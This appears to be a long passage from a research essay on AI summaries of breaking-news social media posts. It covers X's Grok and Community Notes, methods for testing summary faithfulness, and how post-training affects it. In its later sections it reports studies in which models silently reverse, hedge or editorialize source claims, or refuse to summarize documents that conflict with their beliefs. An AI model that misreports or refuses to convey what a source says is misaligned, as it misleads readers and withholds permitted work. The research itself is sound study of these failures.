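X already runs automatic fact-checking on a large scale, so researchers can see how it performs on live posts. Some of this fact-checking happens in Community Notes, which are short corrections that contributors propose for posts. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. When enough users had flagged a post, Grok 4 Fast searched the web and X for evidence, and GPT-5 mini decided whether to write a note. It declined 29 percent of the posts because they didn't seem misleading and 7 percent because it had too little evidence. The researchers used 108,169 ratings to compare the 1,614 AI notes with 1,332 notes that people wrote on the same set of posts.

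Politically moderate raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human ones on a 100-point scale, and the advantage shrank toward both political extremes. X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones, but the AI notes usually came later, so they collected fewer ratings. When the researchers used only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes did slightly better.

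These ratings measure helpfulness, and a false note can seem helpful. Raters who criticized a note marked it as incorrect about equally often whether AI or a person wrote it (24.0 percent for AI, 22.6 percent for people). They were much more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because it treated a joke as a serious claim. The AI writer had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, where a breaking-news summary most needs help.

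People can also ask Grok about a post by tagging it in a reply. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 such requests from January and February 2026. Grok typically answered within a minute. Only 3.3 percent of the questioned posts ever displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first request. A summary that has to appear in the first hour can therefore draw on Grok, but usually not on Community Notes.

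Grok rated 51.4 percent of the questioned posts true, counting only those where it gave a clear verdict. X never displays notes that confirm a post, so 2,981 notes verifying the questioned posts stayed hidden. A crowd summary can avoid that imbalance by reporting confirmations as well as corrections.

Wack and Warren also used Perplexity to judge a sample of the same posts. Its verdicts matched 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of the "false" ones. If 98 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts in this sample were correct, Perplexity would have to be wrong in nearly nine out of ten of the cases where its verdict differed from them. That's possible, but nothing in the study suggests it. Only 30.4 percent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, so readers usually couldn't check the verdicts for themselves.

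Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, studied about 1.67 million requests to Grok and Perplexity from 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with professional fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent. In a later version with 188 posts, which Wack and Warren cite, the figures were 57.9 and 59.3 percent.

By that later measure, Grok agrees with professionals about as well as they agree with each other, which is impressive. The measure doesn't show that 40 percent of Grok's answers are false, because people can disagree about whether a post is false or just misleading. It also can't show that any answer is 98 percent reliable, because the raters disagree too often. In an experiment with 1,592 people, Renault and colleagues also found that AI fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do,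 so readers will tend to believe the mistakes too.

Breaking news is harder to handle than the average post. In June 2025, during Israel's war with Iran, an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport got 6.8 million views on X. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* examined 312 of Grok's replies about it. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 percent of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and Grok sometimes confirmed and denied this within the same minute. Grok began citing the note about a minute after the earliest sign of it. A system could at least detect this kind of inconsistency by answering the same question 20 times, then state nothing as fact if the answers conflict. Twenty matching answers would be weaker evidence than they seem, because they could all share a mistake.

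The improvement after the note also raises a problem, because Grok and Community Notes are not fully independent. Grok relies on Community Notes, and Li and Bakker's note writer relies on Grok to find its evidence. Li and Bakker cite a May 2026 report that eight AI bots now write half of all Community Notes. If a summarizer counts Grok's answer and a note based on Grok's search as two sources, it makes the same mistake as counting each copy of the bridge post separately. Indicator describes research that found people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok's launch, so independent human checks may be becoming rarer.

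Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that better evidence helped in tests of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims. But no curated evidence exists yet for breaking news, such as reports about a bridge twenty minutes after a loud noise. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) advises against trusting Grok on a single fast-moving story, though he accepts that it may be right more often than wrong overall, which is still far short of 49 to 1.

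The models in these studies are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which probably do better. Still, a system shouldn't state a contested claim as fact based on its own verdict until someone shows that, in the first hour of an event, the verdicts it gives with 98 percent confidence are right 98 percent of the time. It can use the verdict to look for more evidence. It can also report with high confidence that officials said the bridge is closed, because it has their post.

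### Updating and withdrawing a summary

A summary that was right at 2:20 may be wrong by 3:00. Each version should therefore give the time of its evidence and briefly explain what has changed since the last one. After the Bend shooting, Lead Stories added a marked update to its article when a county official confirmed the suspect's name. X's story format has no field for such a note.

The system should rewrite a summary when a new independent source appears or a picture turns out to be old, but not when more copies of a rumor appear or a second run of the same model gives a different answer. If the system stops checking a developing story, it should take the summary off the trending page so that readers don't see a days-old account of what is uncertain.

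Here is how the bridge summary might develop if inspectors find no damage.

| Time | Headline | Paragraph | Note on changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:20 p.m. | Loud noise near bridge; collapse unconfirmed | Five people nearby say they heard a loud noise. One widely copied post says the bridge has collapsed, but its author hasn't said how they know. None of the posts is from an official. | First version |
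| 3:00 p.m. | Bridge closed for inspection, officials say | Officials say the bridge is closed for inspection. Two pictures from nearby show it standing, but their timing is unconfirmed. The claim that it has collapsed still traces to one post. | Adds the closure and the pictures |
| 6:00 p.m. | Bridge reopens after inspection | The bridge is open again. Officials say inspectors found no damage. A widely copied post from 2:10 p.m. said the bridge had collapsed, which was false. | The collapse claim, unconfirmed at 3:00, is false |

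The collapse claim is first marked unverified and later corrected. The last version still includes it because many drivers heard it, but the summary can drop it by the next morning.

None of these versions needs a retraction, because each was accurate when it appeared. Suppose the system had instead published "Bridge collapse sparks panic" at 2:20. If it only replaced the headline, everyone who had seen the old one would remain misinformed. The platform knows which accounts it showed the story to, so it can send them a notice: "The 2:20 p.m. version wrongly stated that the bridge had collapsed. It is standing." X similarly alerts people who liked, reposted or replied to a post when a Community Note appears on it. The experiments on corrections suggest that people who saw the false claim benefit most from a correction. To keep people reading these notices, the platform should send one only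 when it stated something false as fact or when the change affects what a reader should do.

Withdrawing a false claim can't reach everyone who saw it. In October 2025, someone proposed a Community Note saying that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston was really from 2017. The note was wrong, and X never approved it. But CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that screenshots of it spread and that Senator Ted Cruz based a post on them, which he later deleted. A published headline can spread further than a draft that few people could see, so a promise to correct mistakes later is a poor reason to lower the threshold for publishing.

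When a summary has falsely accused a named person, the platform should remove the name from every version, because a public version history that preserved the accusation would keep spreading it. The public notice should say only that the platform withdrew a false identification. People who saw the name should get a private notice that names the person and says they are innocent, ideally in words the person has agreed to.

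## Testing whether a summary is faithful to its posts

Researchers usually test a summary by checking whether the source text supports each sentence. LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes the standard format as a set of documents, a claim, and a yes-or-no label for whether the documents support the claim. The label for "The bridge has collapsed" is yes, because 880 of the thousand posts say so.

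This works well for a news article, because its publisher has already decided what to state as fact. Nobody has made that decision for a crowd's posts, so a test of crowd summaries also has to check whether the summary should have stated the claim as fact.

### How the main methods score one sentence

The oldest automatic methods compare words. ROUGE, from 2004, measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) points out that such scores don't measure whether a text is correct.

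Later methods used entailment models, which take two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimate the probability that the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The simplest version of SummaC (2022) compares each summary sentence with every source sentence and keeps the highest score for each summary sentence. *Faithful by Design* (2026) still uses entailment to score 1,800 AI-written summaries of clinical trials, by the share of sentences whose probability of support is above 0.5.

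One sentence can contain several claims, so other methods split it up before checking it. In *CLATTER* (2025), a model breaks a sentence into its smallest claims and checks each against the document. The sentence fails if any claim lacks support. *HalluScan* (2026) gives partial credit by scoring the fraction of claims that are supported.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a test for human judges. A sentence *s* passes if a typical listener would agree with the statement "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the source. The paper left the quality of the source to other tests.

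Many researchers now give a language model the documents and the summary and ask whether the documents support the summary. They call such a model a judge.

| Method | Likely score for "The bridge has collapsed" | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.89 out of 1, even if the person's summary was "The bridge has not collapsed" | The two sentences differ by one word |
| Entailment, keeping the best match | Close to 1 | Hundreds of posts make the same claim, and the pictures can't lower the highest score |
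| Splitting into claims | 1 of 1 supported | The sentence contains only one claim |
| Attribution to a source | Pass | "According to this post, the bridge has collapsed" is true |
| Language-model judge | Probably a pass | Most posts agree, though a careful judge may notice the pictures |

These tests can give a better summary sentence a lower score. "One post says the bridge has collapsed, and 879 posts repeat it" is true of the collection, but an entailment model that checks the sentence against one post at a time would probably reject it, because no single post contains all of that information. A designer who used this score to choose between two summarization models could end up with the one that states the rumor as fact.

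Splitting a summary into claims can also erase the difference between a careful summary and a careless one. If a program reduces "One unverified post says the bridge has collapsed" to "The bridge has collapsed", both sentences get the same score. Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, describe a check that every name, place, date and number in a sentence appears in at least one of the claims. A crowd summary needs a similar check for who made each claim. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) reports that the documents supported 99 percent of the claims its method extracted. It also measures whether missing context would change a fact-checker's verdict. That test is more useful here because "one unverified post says" is that kind of context.

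### How good the best checkers are

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 human-labeled datasets, and its test set has 29,320 claims. It ranks checkers by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. A checker that accepted every claim would score 50 percent.

The best systems score just under 80 percent. Hobbs and Hinson (*GauntletScore*, 2026) report 79.51 percent for a system that their company sells and 79.45 percent for the best published model, nimble-v4-max, a difference far too small to matter. Their system combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. It accepted 81.9 percent of supported claims and caught 77.2 percent of unsupported ones. One of the three models, used alone, accepted 89.1 percent and caught 66.6 percent.

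These rates would produce many false alarms in a system that writes mostly supported sentences. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences are unsupported. The combined system would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 172 of the other 950, so fewer than one flag in five would be right. Errors are also harder to find in long inputs. On full-length news articles with summaries of several sentences, the combined system had the highest score on the leaderboard but still missed 24 of 57 unsupported summaries.

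Showing a judge model examples labeled by people can make it much more accurate. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on FaithBench, a set of summaries chosen because existing checkers disagreed about them. Without labeled examples, the best judge reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8 percent. The same model reached 84.0 percent when it was shown nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors marked by people. A test of crowd summaries could have people label a few summaries of each set of posts, then show those labeled summaries to the judge.

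Newer models don't reliably write more faithful summaries. Hobbs and Hinson cite the October 2026 leaderboard from Vectara, a company that measures how often models add unsupported material when they summarize articles. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates between 6.5 and 19.2 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes a test closer to what a crowd summary needs. It calls a conclusion "smoothed" if some evidence supports it, but the evidence as a whole doesn't justify stating it so strongly or broadly. The method extracts the main conclusions from an AI-written research report. One model searches the cited documents for support, and another searches for anything that limits or contradicts each conclusion. The system then groups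 this evidence by topic, and a judge scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

The researchers treat scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of research questions, 25 to 27 percent of the conclusions from GPT-5.6 Sol scored that high, compared with 45 to 54 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research.

In the bridge example, the second search would find the two pictures, so "The bridge has collapsed" should score badly. But the method searches only the documents that a report cites, so if a summary displayed only ten copies of the rumor, the search would miss the pictures. A tester would have to run the method on every post the system retrieved. Even then, it would find little at 2:20 p.m., before anyone had posted a picture. The method also doesn't check whether supporting documents share an origin.

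### What existing datasets leave out

Several datasets cover part of what a test of crowd summaries needs.

| Dataset | What it offers | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| PHEME | 330 rumor threads with 4,842 tweets, labeled for stance and for whether each rumor proved true | Summaries to grade |
| CrisisFACTS, which began in 2022 | Posts and news about disasters, from which systems produce daily lists of facts | A score for stating rumors as fact; it grades how much a list covers and how much it repeats |
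| Microblog opinion summaries, from 2022 | 3,100 summaries, written by journalists, that separate the main story from majority and minority opinions | Labels for whether anyone had verified the main story when people posted |
| Key point analysis, from 2020 | Arguments matched to short statements of opinion, so that a program can count how many people make each point | Any check on whether those people are independent sources |

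No public dataset appears to combine a stream of posts, the origin of each post, what people could have known at a given time, and summaries graded on whether they stated rumors as fact. The PHEME threads, which Zubiaga and colleagues analyzed, come closest on rumors, and the opinion summaries come closest on wording. Audits of public chatbots don't fill this gap because they use questions instead of streams of posts.

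### Building a suitable test

A test could start with rumors that have since been resolved. For each rumor, the testers collect the posts in order up to a set time, and the system summarizes only those posts.

Annotators label each post's origin and whether it supports, denies, questions or merely comments on the claim. They then label the claim's status at the cutoff, as *Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media* (2017) classifies a rumor by its status "at the time of posting". The annotators who assign this label must not see later posts or know the outcome.

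| Label for the collapse claim | 2:20 p.m. | 3:00 p.m. | 6:00 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | One | One | One |
| Evidence against it | None | Two undated pictures | Inspectors found no damage |
| Standing | Unverified | Unverified | False |

A summary that called the collapse false at 2:20 would misstate the evidence available then, even though the bridge turned out not to have collapsed. Without this rule, a summary could pass the test with a lucky guess.

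Each stream also needs paired versions that differ in only one way. The first two can repeat the earlier check, with 879 copies in one and 8 in the other, and the account of the bridge should stay the same. A third version replaces a few of the copies with reports from people who separately watched the bridge fall, and here the account should change. Without this third version, a system that ignored all agreement would pass.

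Some test streams should include jokes that are obvious only from the replies, and forged news pages like the one that invented a Bondi Beach rescuer. Others should include accurate early warnings, like Li Wenliang's, from a few well-placed people. These warnings would reveal whether a system does well on the forgeries only because it dismisses anything unofficial.

The wording needs to vary too. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested systems that condense conversations into notes for an AI model to use later. The researchers wrote the same false claim, that a user named Alice had become an administrator, in five styles, including a formal one and one that buried the claim in small talk about a coffee machine. Two widely used systems, mem0 and LangMem, recorded all five versions as confident, dated facts.

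A test with too few claims can give the wrong answer. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) studied whether the doubt attached to a claim survives when a model compresses its notes. It compared stating the doubt in a labeled field, such as "CERTAINTY: rumor", with stating it in parentheses. With ten office-related claims, the labeled field improved retention by only 3.7 percentage points on each of two Claude models, which could have been chance. With 60 claims of seven kinds, the improvement was over 15 points on both. A summary test that used only posts about one topic, such as bridges, could mislead designers in the same way.

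### Hiding the outcome from the model

A model's training data may include how a rumor ended. Any current model was probably trained on reports of the Charlie Hebdo shooting, one of the PHEME events, so it could use that training to leave out false rumors without weighing the posts. It would then do well on the test but fail on new events.

The best protection is to use events that happened after the model's training ended, with web search turned off. Testers then have to replace the streams regularly, and they can keep some private so that they don't end up in training data. Google DeepMind (2025) keeps part of its FACTS benchmarks private. These benchmarks include a test of whether answers stay faithful to a supplied document, on which models from late 2025 scored between 62 and 74 percent, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*.

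Inventing people and places gives testers more control. When Metales and colleagues gave models false claims about invented people without any reports, the models accepted at most 1 percent of them, so memory helped very little. Testers can also rename everything in a real stream, but a model may still recognize a famous attack from its details, and renaming doesn't work for a photograph of a landmark.

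Testers can check for leaks by asking the model how the event ended without showing it any posts. If it answers correctly, they should drop the stream. They can also run the real and renamed versions of a stream side by side. If the model flags a false rumor as doubtful only when the posts use the real names, it is probably relying on memory.

### Measuring the errors

The test needs at least four measures, because a system can improve on one by getting worse on another.

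| Measure | What counts as an error | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked assertions | An unverified claim stated as fact | Unverified claims the summary reports |
| Needless hedges | A confirmed claim worded as doubtful | Confirmed claims the summary reports |
| Wrong numbers | A wrong or misleading number of people, posts or sources | Statements about how many people or sources there are |
| Omitted contrary evidence | A claim reported without the strongest evidence against it | Reported claims that have such evidence |

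When a bridge closure is confirmed, "The bridge may be closed" is a needless hedge, but "Officials say the bridge is closed" is not, because attribution alone doesn't cast doubt on the claim. Graders should also count claims that a summary makes only through a noun phrase, such as "bridge collapse".

When a summary states a wrong number, the size of the error matters as well as how often such errors happen. If a claim has one source, "Two posts say" is a small mistake and "Hundreds of witnesses say" is a serious one. Testers can measure the size as the absolute value of log₁₀(stated number ÷ correct number), which is 0 for a correct number, 0.3 for a number off by a factor of two, and 2.9 for a summary that reports 880 sources instead of one. Vague words such as "users" need their own rule. For example, graders could count "users" as wrong whenever only one person made the claim independently.

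A system could avoid all four errors by reporting almost nothing, so the testers also need a list of the claims a good summary of each stream should include. They should report how many of those claims the system covered.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a checklist that a judge could adapt for these measures. The checklist covers whether a summary omits hedges such as "may", presents a speculative idea as an established fact, or attributes one source's claim to a "broader consensus".

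### Two systems with opposite faults

Suppose two systems summarize the same streams, and each reports 100 unverified and 80 confirmed claims.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims stated as fact | 20 of 100 (20%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Confirmed claims hedged | 4 of 80 (5%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
| Total errors | 24 | 50 |
| Claims worded correctly | 87% | 72% |

System A has the higher overall accuracy score. But if stating an unverified claim as fact does *w* times as much harm as hedging a confirmed one, A's total harm is 20*w* + 4 and B's is 2*w* + 48. B does less harm when *w* is above about 2.4.

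The earlier estimate for the bridge was that a false statement does 49 times as much harm as a true one does good. Even if half of the unverified claims turn out to be true, stating one as fact does about 24 times as much harm on average as a needless hedge. B is therefore much better for breaking news of this kind, and better still when the claims accuse people. A would suit summaries of product reviews or reactions to a film, where a mistake does little harm and constant hedging would be tiresome to read.

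Neither system is good enough for emergency instructions. System A might report an evacuation that nobody ordered, and system B might write that officials "may have" ordered one when they had.

System B's plain statements are much more trustworthy than System A's. A states 96 claims as fact, and 21 percent of them are unverified. B states only 34 as fact, and 6 percent are unverified. But a third of the claims that B words as doubtful are confirmed, compared with 5 percent for A. Readers of B may learn to ignore its doubtful wording, even for the 98 claims where it is justified.

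A designer should look at the individual errors before choosing. If 40 of B's 48 needless hedges involve official announcements, a rule to report those announcements as "officials say" could lower the rate from 60 to 10 percent, which would make B the better choice for almost any use.

A hundred claims are also too few for a precise estimate. With 2 errors in 100, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6 to 7 percent. The range is wider if the claims come from only a few events, because a system that misreads the posts about one event may get several claims about it wrong.

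### When the grader is wrong

If a language model grades the summaries, its mistakes affect the scores. Suppose it catches 90 percent of unmarked assertions but also flags 5 percent of the cases where there is none. If the true rate is *t*, the measured rate will be 0.9*t* + 0.05(1 − *t*). System A's measured rate would be 22 percent, close to its true rate of 20 percent. System B's would be 6.7 percent instead of 2 percent, and nearly three-quarters of the errors flagged for B would be false alarms.

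Testers can correct for this if they know how often the judge is wrong. The true rate is then *t* = (reported rate − 0.05)/0.85. They can estimate the judge's error rates by having people label a random sample of the same summaries. This sample has to be larger for better systems, because false alarms make up more of their reported rates.

Different judges can give very different results. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had two models check the same 1,000 summaries. GPT-5.2 found unsupported material in none of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.5 percent. A human review concluded that GPT-5.2 was too generous, giving high scores even to summaries with small factual errors.

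A judge that reads the posts may share the repetition bias of the system it grades. Metales and colleagues let models answer "Unsure" about false claims concerning invented people. Phi4 chose "Unsure" 68 percent of the time after one report, but only 4 percent of the time after three identical reports. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 89 to 41 percent. A judge like this could accept "The bridge has collapsed" because of the same repeated posts that misled the summarizer.

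Kwon avoided this problem by showing the judge only the compressed text and one claim. The judge reports whether the text states the claim as fact, qualifies it, or leaves it out. For a crowd summary, a program could compare that answer with the standing that annotators had already assigned to the claim. The judge would never read the posts, so repetition in them couldn't influence it. To catch summaries that keep a hedge but change its strength, testers could add a certainty judge like the one Belem and colleagues used.

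Kwon's judge agreed with 43 of 50 labels assigned by hand, for a score of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. But in an early version of the program, when a note contained two expressions of doubt, the judge often listed both in a format the program couldn't read, and the program recorded that no doubt had survived. This bug made labeled fields look 9.3 points better than parentheses, when the difference on the same design was 4.0. Saving the judge's raw answers, as Kwon now does, makes such errors much easier to find.

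Human labels need checking as well. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) found that people often call a summary faithful when most of its sentences are, even though the usual definition requires all of them to be. Of 78 sentences that five models had all flagged in summaries people had approved, 61 were found on review to be unsupported. Annotators should therefore grade one sentence at a time. Otherwise, three accurate sentences about traffic in a crowd summary could lead them to overlook a false one about a collapse.

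A model's explanations can also change people's minds. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) asked two people to review cases where the original label and two models didn't all agree. The reviewers agreed with each other in 83 to 88 percent of cases. When both models disagreed with the original label, the reviewers sided with the models in 15 of 21 cases from one dataset and 55 of 63 from another. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but the reviewers had read the models' explanations first, which may have persuaded them. For a crowd summary, annotators should label each sentence before seeing any model's verdict, and a third person should settle their disagreements.

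## Training models to report claims without endorsing or changing them

Once a test shows which mistakes a model makes, its developer can try to train them out. The obvious one to start with is stating the crowd's claim as true, as in "The bridge has collapsed". But a model that learns only to avoid repeating falsehoods may write "Users say the bridge is standing" when nearly all of them said it had fallen. This is silent correction, which means changing or reversing a source's claim without telling the reader. Even if the bridge is standing, the sentence misreports the posts, and it doesn't address the rumor for drivers who have heard it.

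Silent correction can also introduce factual errors, because a model corrects claims toward what it learned in training, which may be out of date. That is presumably why Grok denied, in Full Fact's trial, that Zohran Mamdani was New York's mayor. Training has to discourage both endorsing claims and changing them, because discouraging only one can cause the other.

Developers do this in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns to make the better of two answers to the same prompt more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

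### How post-training can cause silent correction

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested how models summarize claims that contradict what they learned in training. Its dataset, FaithConflict, has 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differ only in their central claim, which fits the model's beliefs in one and conflicts with them in the other. For example, one document says that infants should sleep on their backs, and the other says they should sleep on their stomachs. Each document is about 264 words long and presents its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions.

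The researchers collected one-sentence summaries from 22 checkpoints, which are saved versions of models, some from different stages of the same model's training. A judge model sorted the summaries into eight categories. On a sample of 100 summaries, its judgments of whether each was faithful always matched those of the majority of five people.

| Category | What the summary does | Counts as faithful |
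|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Reports the claim unchanged | Yes |
| Transparent disclaimer | Reports the claim and adds a separate note that it may be wrong | Yes |
| Hedging | Weakens the claim, for example from "confirmed" to "claims" | No |
| Editorial labeling | Adds a judgment such as "falsely" | No |
| Appended correction | Reports the claim, then contradicts it | No |
| Interpretive reframing | Calls the document fiction, satire or a thought experiment | No |
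| Refusal | Declines to summarize | No |
| Silent inversion | Reports the opposite, with no sign of a change | No |

The main measure, FaithGap, is the percentage of faithful summaries for documents that fit the model's beliefs minus the percentage for documents that conflict with them. When models were simply asked for a summary, the gap ranged from 3.8 points for a version of Tulu-3 8B without safety training to 32.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Claude faithfully summarized 99.0 percent of the documents that fit its beliefs and 66.7 percent of those that conflicted with them.

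The FaithGap counts every departure from the source, including those a reader can see. More than half of Claude's failures on the conflicting documents were refusals, which are useless as summaries but don't mislead anyone about the document's contents. On safety topics, such as health misinformation and social prejudice, Claude silently reversed only 1.3 percent of claims.

Some developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training, which allowed the researchers to see where the gap grew.

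| Model | FaithGap after supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimization | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

Preference optimization made Tulu-3 70B much less faithful on safety topics. Its rate of silent reversals rose from 6.2 to 46.9 percent, while its rate of hedging rose only from 2.3 to 4.9 percent.

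Zahraei and colleagues suspect that the preference data marked faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answers. To test this, they trained their own models with and without the examples that taught safe behavior. Without those examples, the gap after preference optimization fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points on safety topics but grew on mathematics and general facts. They call safety training a primary driver of the problem on safety topics, yet most of the gap there remained without it. In exchange for this small improvement, the models' safety score fell from 80.1 to 48.4.

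Training may be part of the reason models correct their sources, because it can reward them for doing so. Tulu 3's reward model, which scores answers during training, was tested on pairs of faithful and unfaithful responses. It scored the faithful one higher in 97.4 percent of pairs on contested questions and 78.6 percent on safety topics, but in only 23.1 percent when the document made a false factual claim, such as that the Sun orbits the Earth.

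Asking models to reason before answering had mixed effects. Llama-3.1-70B's gap grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points, while the gaps of the preference-trained Tulu-3 70B models shrank by about five points. Claude's rate of faithful summaries fell to 10.3 percent for conflicting documents and 42.4 percent even for agreeable ones, often because it treated the document as fabricated or satirical. The researchers had in fact invented the studies, but Claude's task was to report what the documents claimed.

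An instruction to report only what the document states helped most models, but made four of 15 worse. It raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on conflicting documents from 78.6 to 96.1 percent. Gemma-3 12B had been reporting the documents' false claims about social groups and adding a separate note of disagreement. The instruction forbade any "knowledge, opinion, or judgment", so the notes disappeared, and Gemma's faithfulness on those topics dropped from 86.9 to 60.6 percent. A prompt for crowd summaries should explicitly allow a separate note of disagreement.

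### Who says it and how strongly

Unlike a crowd summary, each summary in FaithConflict covers a single, polished report. Models also seem to silently correct a claim only when it contradicts a confident belief, since the gap was close to zero on contested political and moral questions. A model's training data can't include whether a particular bridge fell an hour ago, so the model is less likely to reverse that rumor than a claim that vaccines alter human DNA.

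A smaller test by Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, a task much closer to summarizing a crowd. Given direct prompts, seven models summarized 37.2 to 45.7 percent of the posts unfaithfully. About two-thirds of those failures were hedging. Silent reversals almost disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses.

But the judge's instructions count "claims" and even "according to the document" as hedging. When a source says a study "confirmed" something, changing that to "claims" does weaken it. For an anonymous post, "one user claims" may be what the reader needs, though "says" would be more neutral. If all the hedges in the Reddit test were proper attributions, the average failure rate would be about 13 percent instead of 41. Some probably did weaken the poster's statement, so the right figure is in between.

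The instructions can also be too lenient for a crowd summary. Under them, "A study confirmed that" counts as faithful if the document used the word "confirmed", so "Users confirmed that the bridge has collapsed" could pass by the same standard. A developer who trained a summarizer on these labels unchanged would discourage it from attributing claims and encourage it to endorse them.

The conflict disappears if the labels record who asserts a claim separately from how strongly they assert it. If a post says, "The bridge has definitely collapsed," the labels would identify the poster as the source and separately record that the poster expressed certainty.

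| Summary | Names the speaker | Keeps the claim | Keeps the speaker's certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One user says the bridge has definitely collapsed" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The bridge has definitely collapsed" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "One user says the bridge may have collapsed" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "One user says the bridge is definitely standing" | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the first summary is right, and it would still be right if the summarizer expressed doubt in a separate clause. FaithConflict's transparent disclaimers work the same way, so its standard differs from the one for crowd summaries mainly on attribution.

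### Examples to imitate

A supervised training example pairs a set of posts with the summary the model should write. Writing thousands of these by hand would take a long time, but software can produce drafts. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that splits documents into single claims, ties each claim to the exact words it came from, groups equivalent claims and flags conflicts. Every sentence of the summary ends with identifiers that lead back to its sources. On news articles, the share of sources it found for claims with more than one source rose from 38 to 64 percent, and people could check a claim 3.4 times as fast. The system doesn't decide which sources are independent, so someone would still have to add that step.

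Other examples can teach a model to follow its input instead of its memory. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) contains 99,094 passages in which software replaced a name or similar detail with another of the same type. The model gets the answer right only if it uses the altered passage. This should discourage the model from silently correcting claims, but it also rewards repeating them without attribution. For a crowd summary, the target answer should be "One post says", followed by the altered detail.

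Training can also match a model's hedges to its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and estimated the model's confidence from how well they agreed, much as Liu and Cohan did. The researchers added "likely" to answers with confidence between 0.55 and 0.70, "certain" to those above 0.90, and so on, then fine-tuned the model on the results. On a scale where 0.5 means hedges are unrelated to confidence and 1 means they match it perfectly, OLMo2 13B improved from 0.52 to 0.78. Its accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

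This method measures the model's own doubt, which is the wrong kind for a crowd summary. A model that has read 880 copies of a rumor may answer "collapsed" ten times out of ten, and so learn to call the collapse certain. A developer could keep the method but base the wording on the evidence, using "Three people say they saw" when there are three witnesses. Eikema and colleagues got better results from hedges inside the sentence than from a phrase at the end (0.71 versus 0.59 for Tulu 3). Attributions would probably also work better inside the sentence.

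The examples should also teach how much a source's identity matters. Fine-tuning can preserve most of a model's preference for official sources, as Schuster and colleagues found when they trained against repetition bias. Simply asking a model to rate its sources may achieve little. In a preliminary test for *ConflictScore* (2026), doing so raised a model's score on questions about common misconceptions from 85.03 to 85.19.

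A more direct approach is to train on matched examples that attribute the same claim to different sources. "The bridge is unsafe" becomes "Officials say the bridge is unsafe" in one and "An anonymous user says the bridge is unsafe" in the other. Neither summary states the claim as fact, because even officials can be wrong. If training rewards official sources too much, a model can raise its score by crediting officials with claims they never made. Scoring should therefore include checking every named source against the list of posts.

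### Preference pairs that punish both errors

Preference data can reduce silent correction as well as cause it. Zahraei and colleagues reran the preference stage for Tulu-3 8B with 1,119 pairs in which the better answer was a faithful summary of a claim the model disagreed with. The FaithGap fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points, a large improvement for so little data, but nobody measured whether the model became less safe or less capable.

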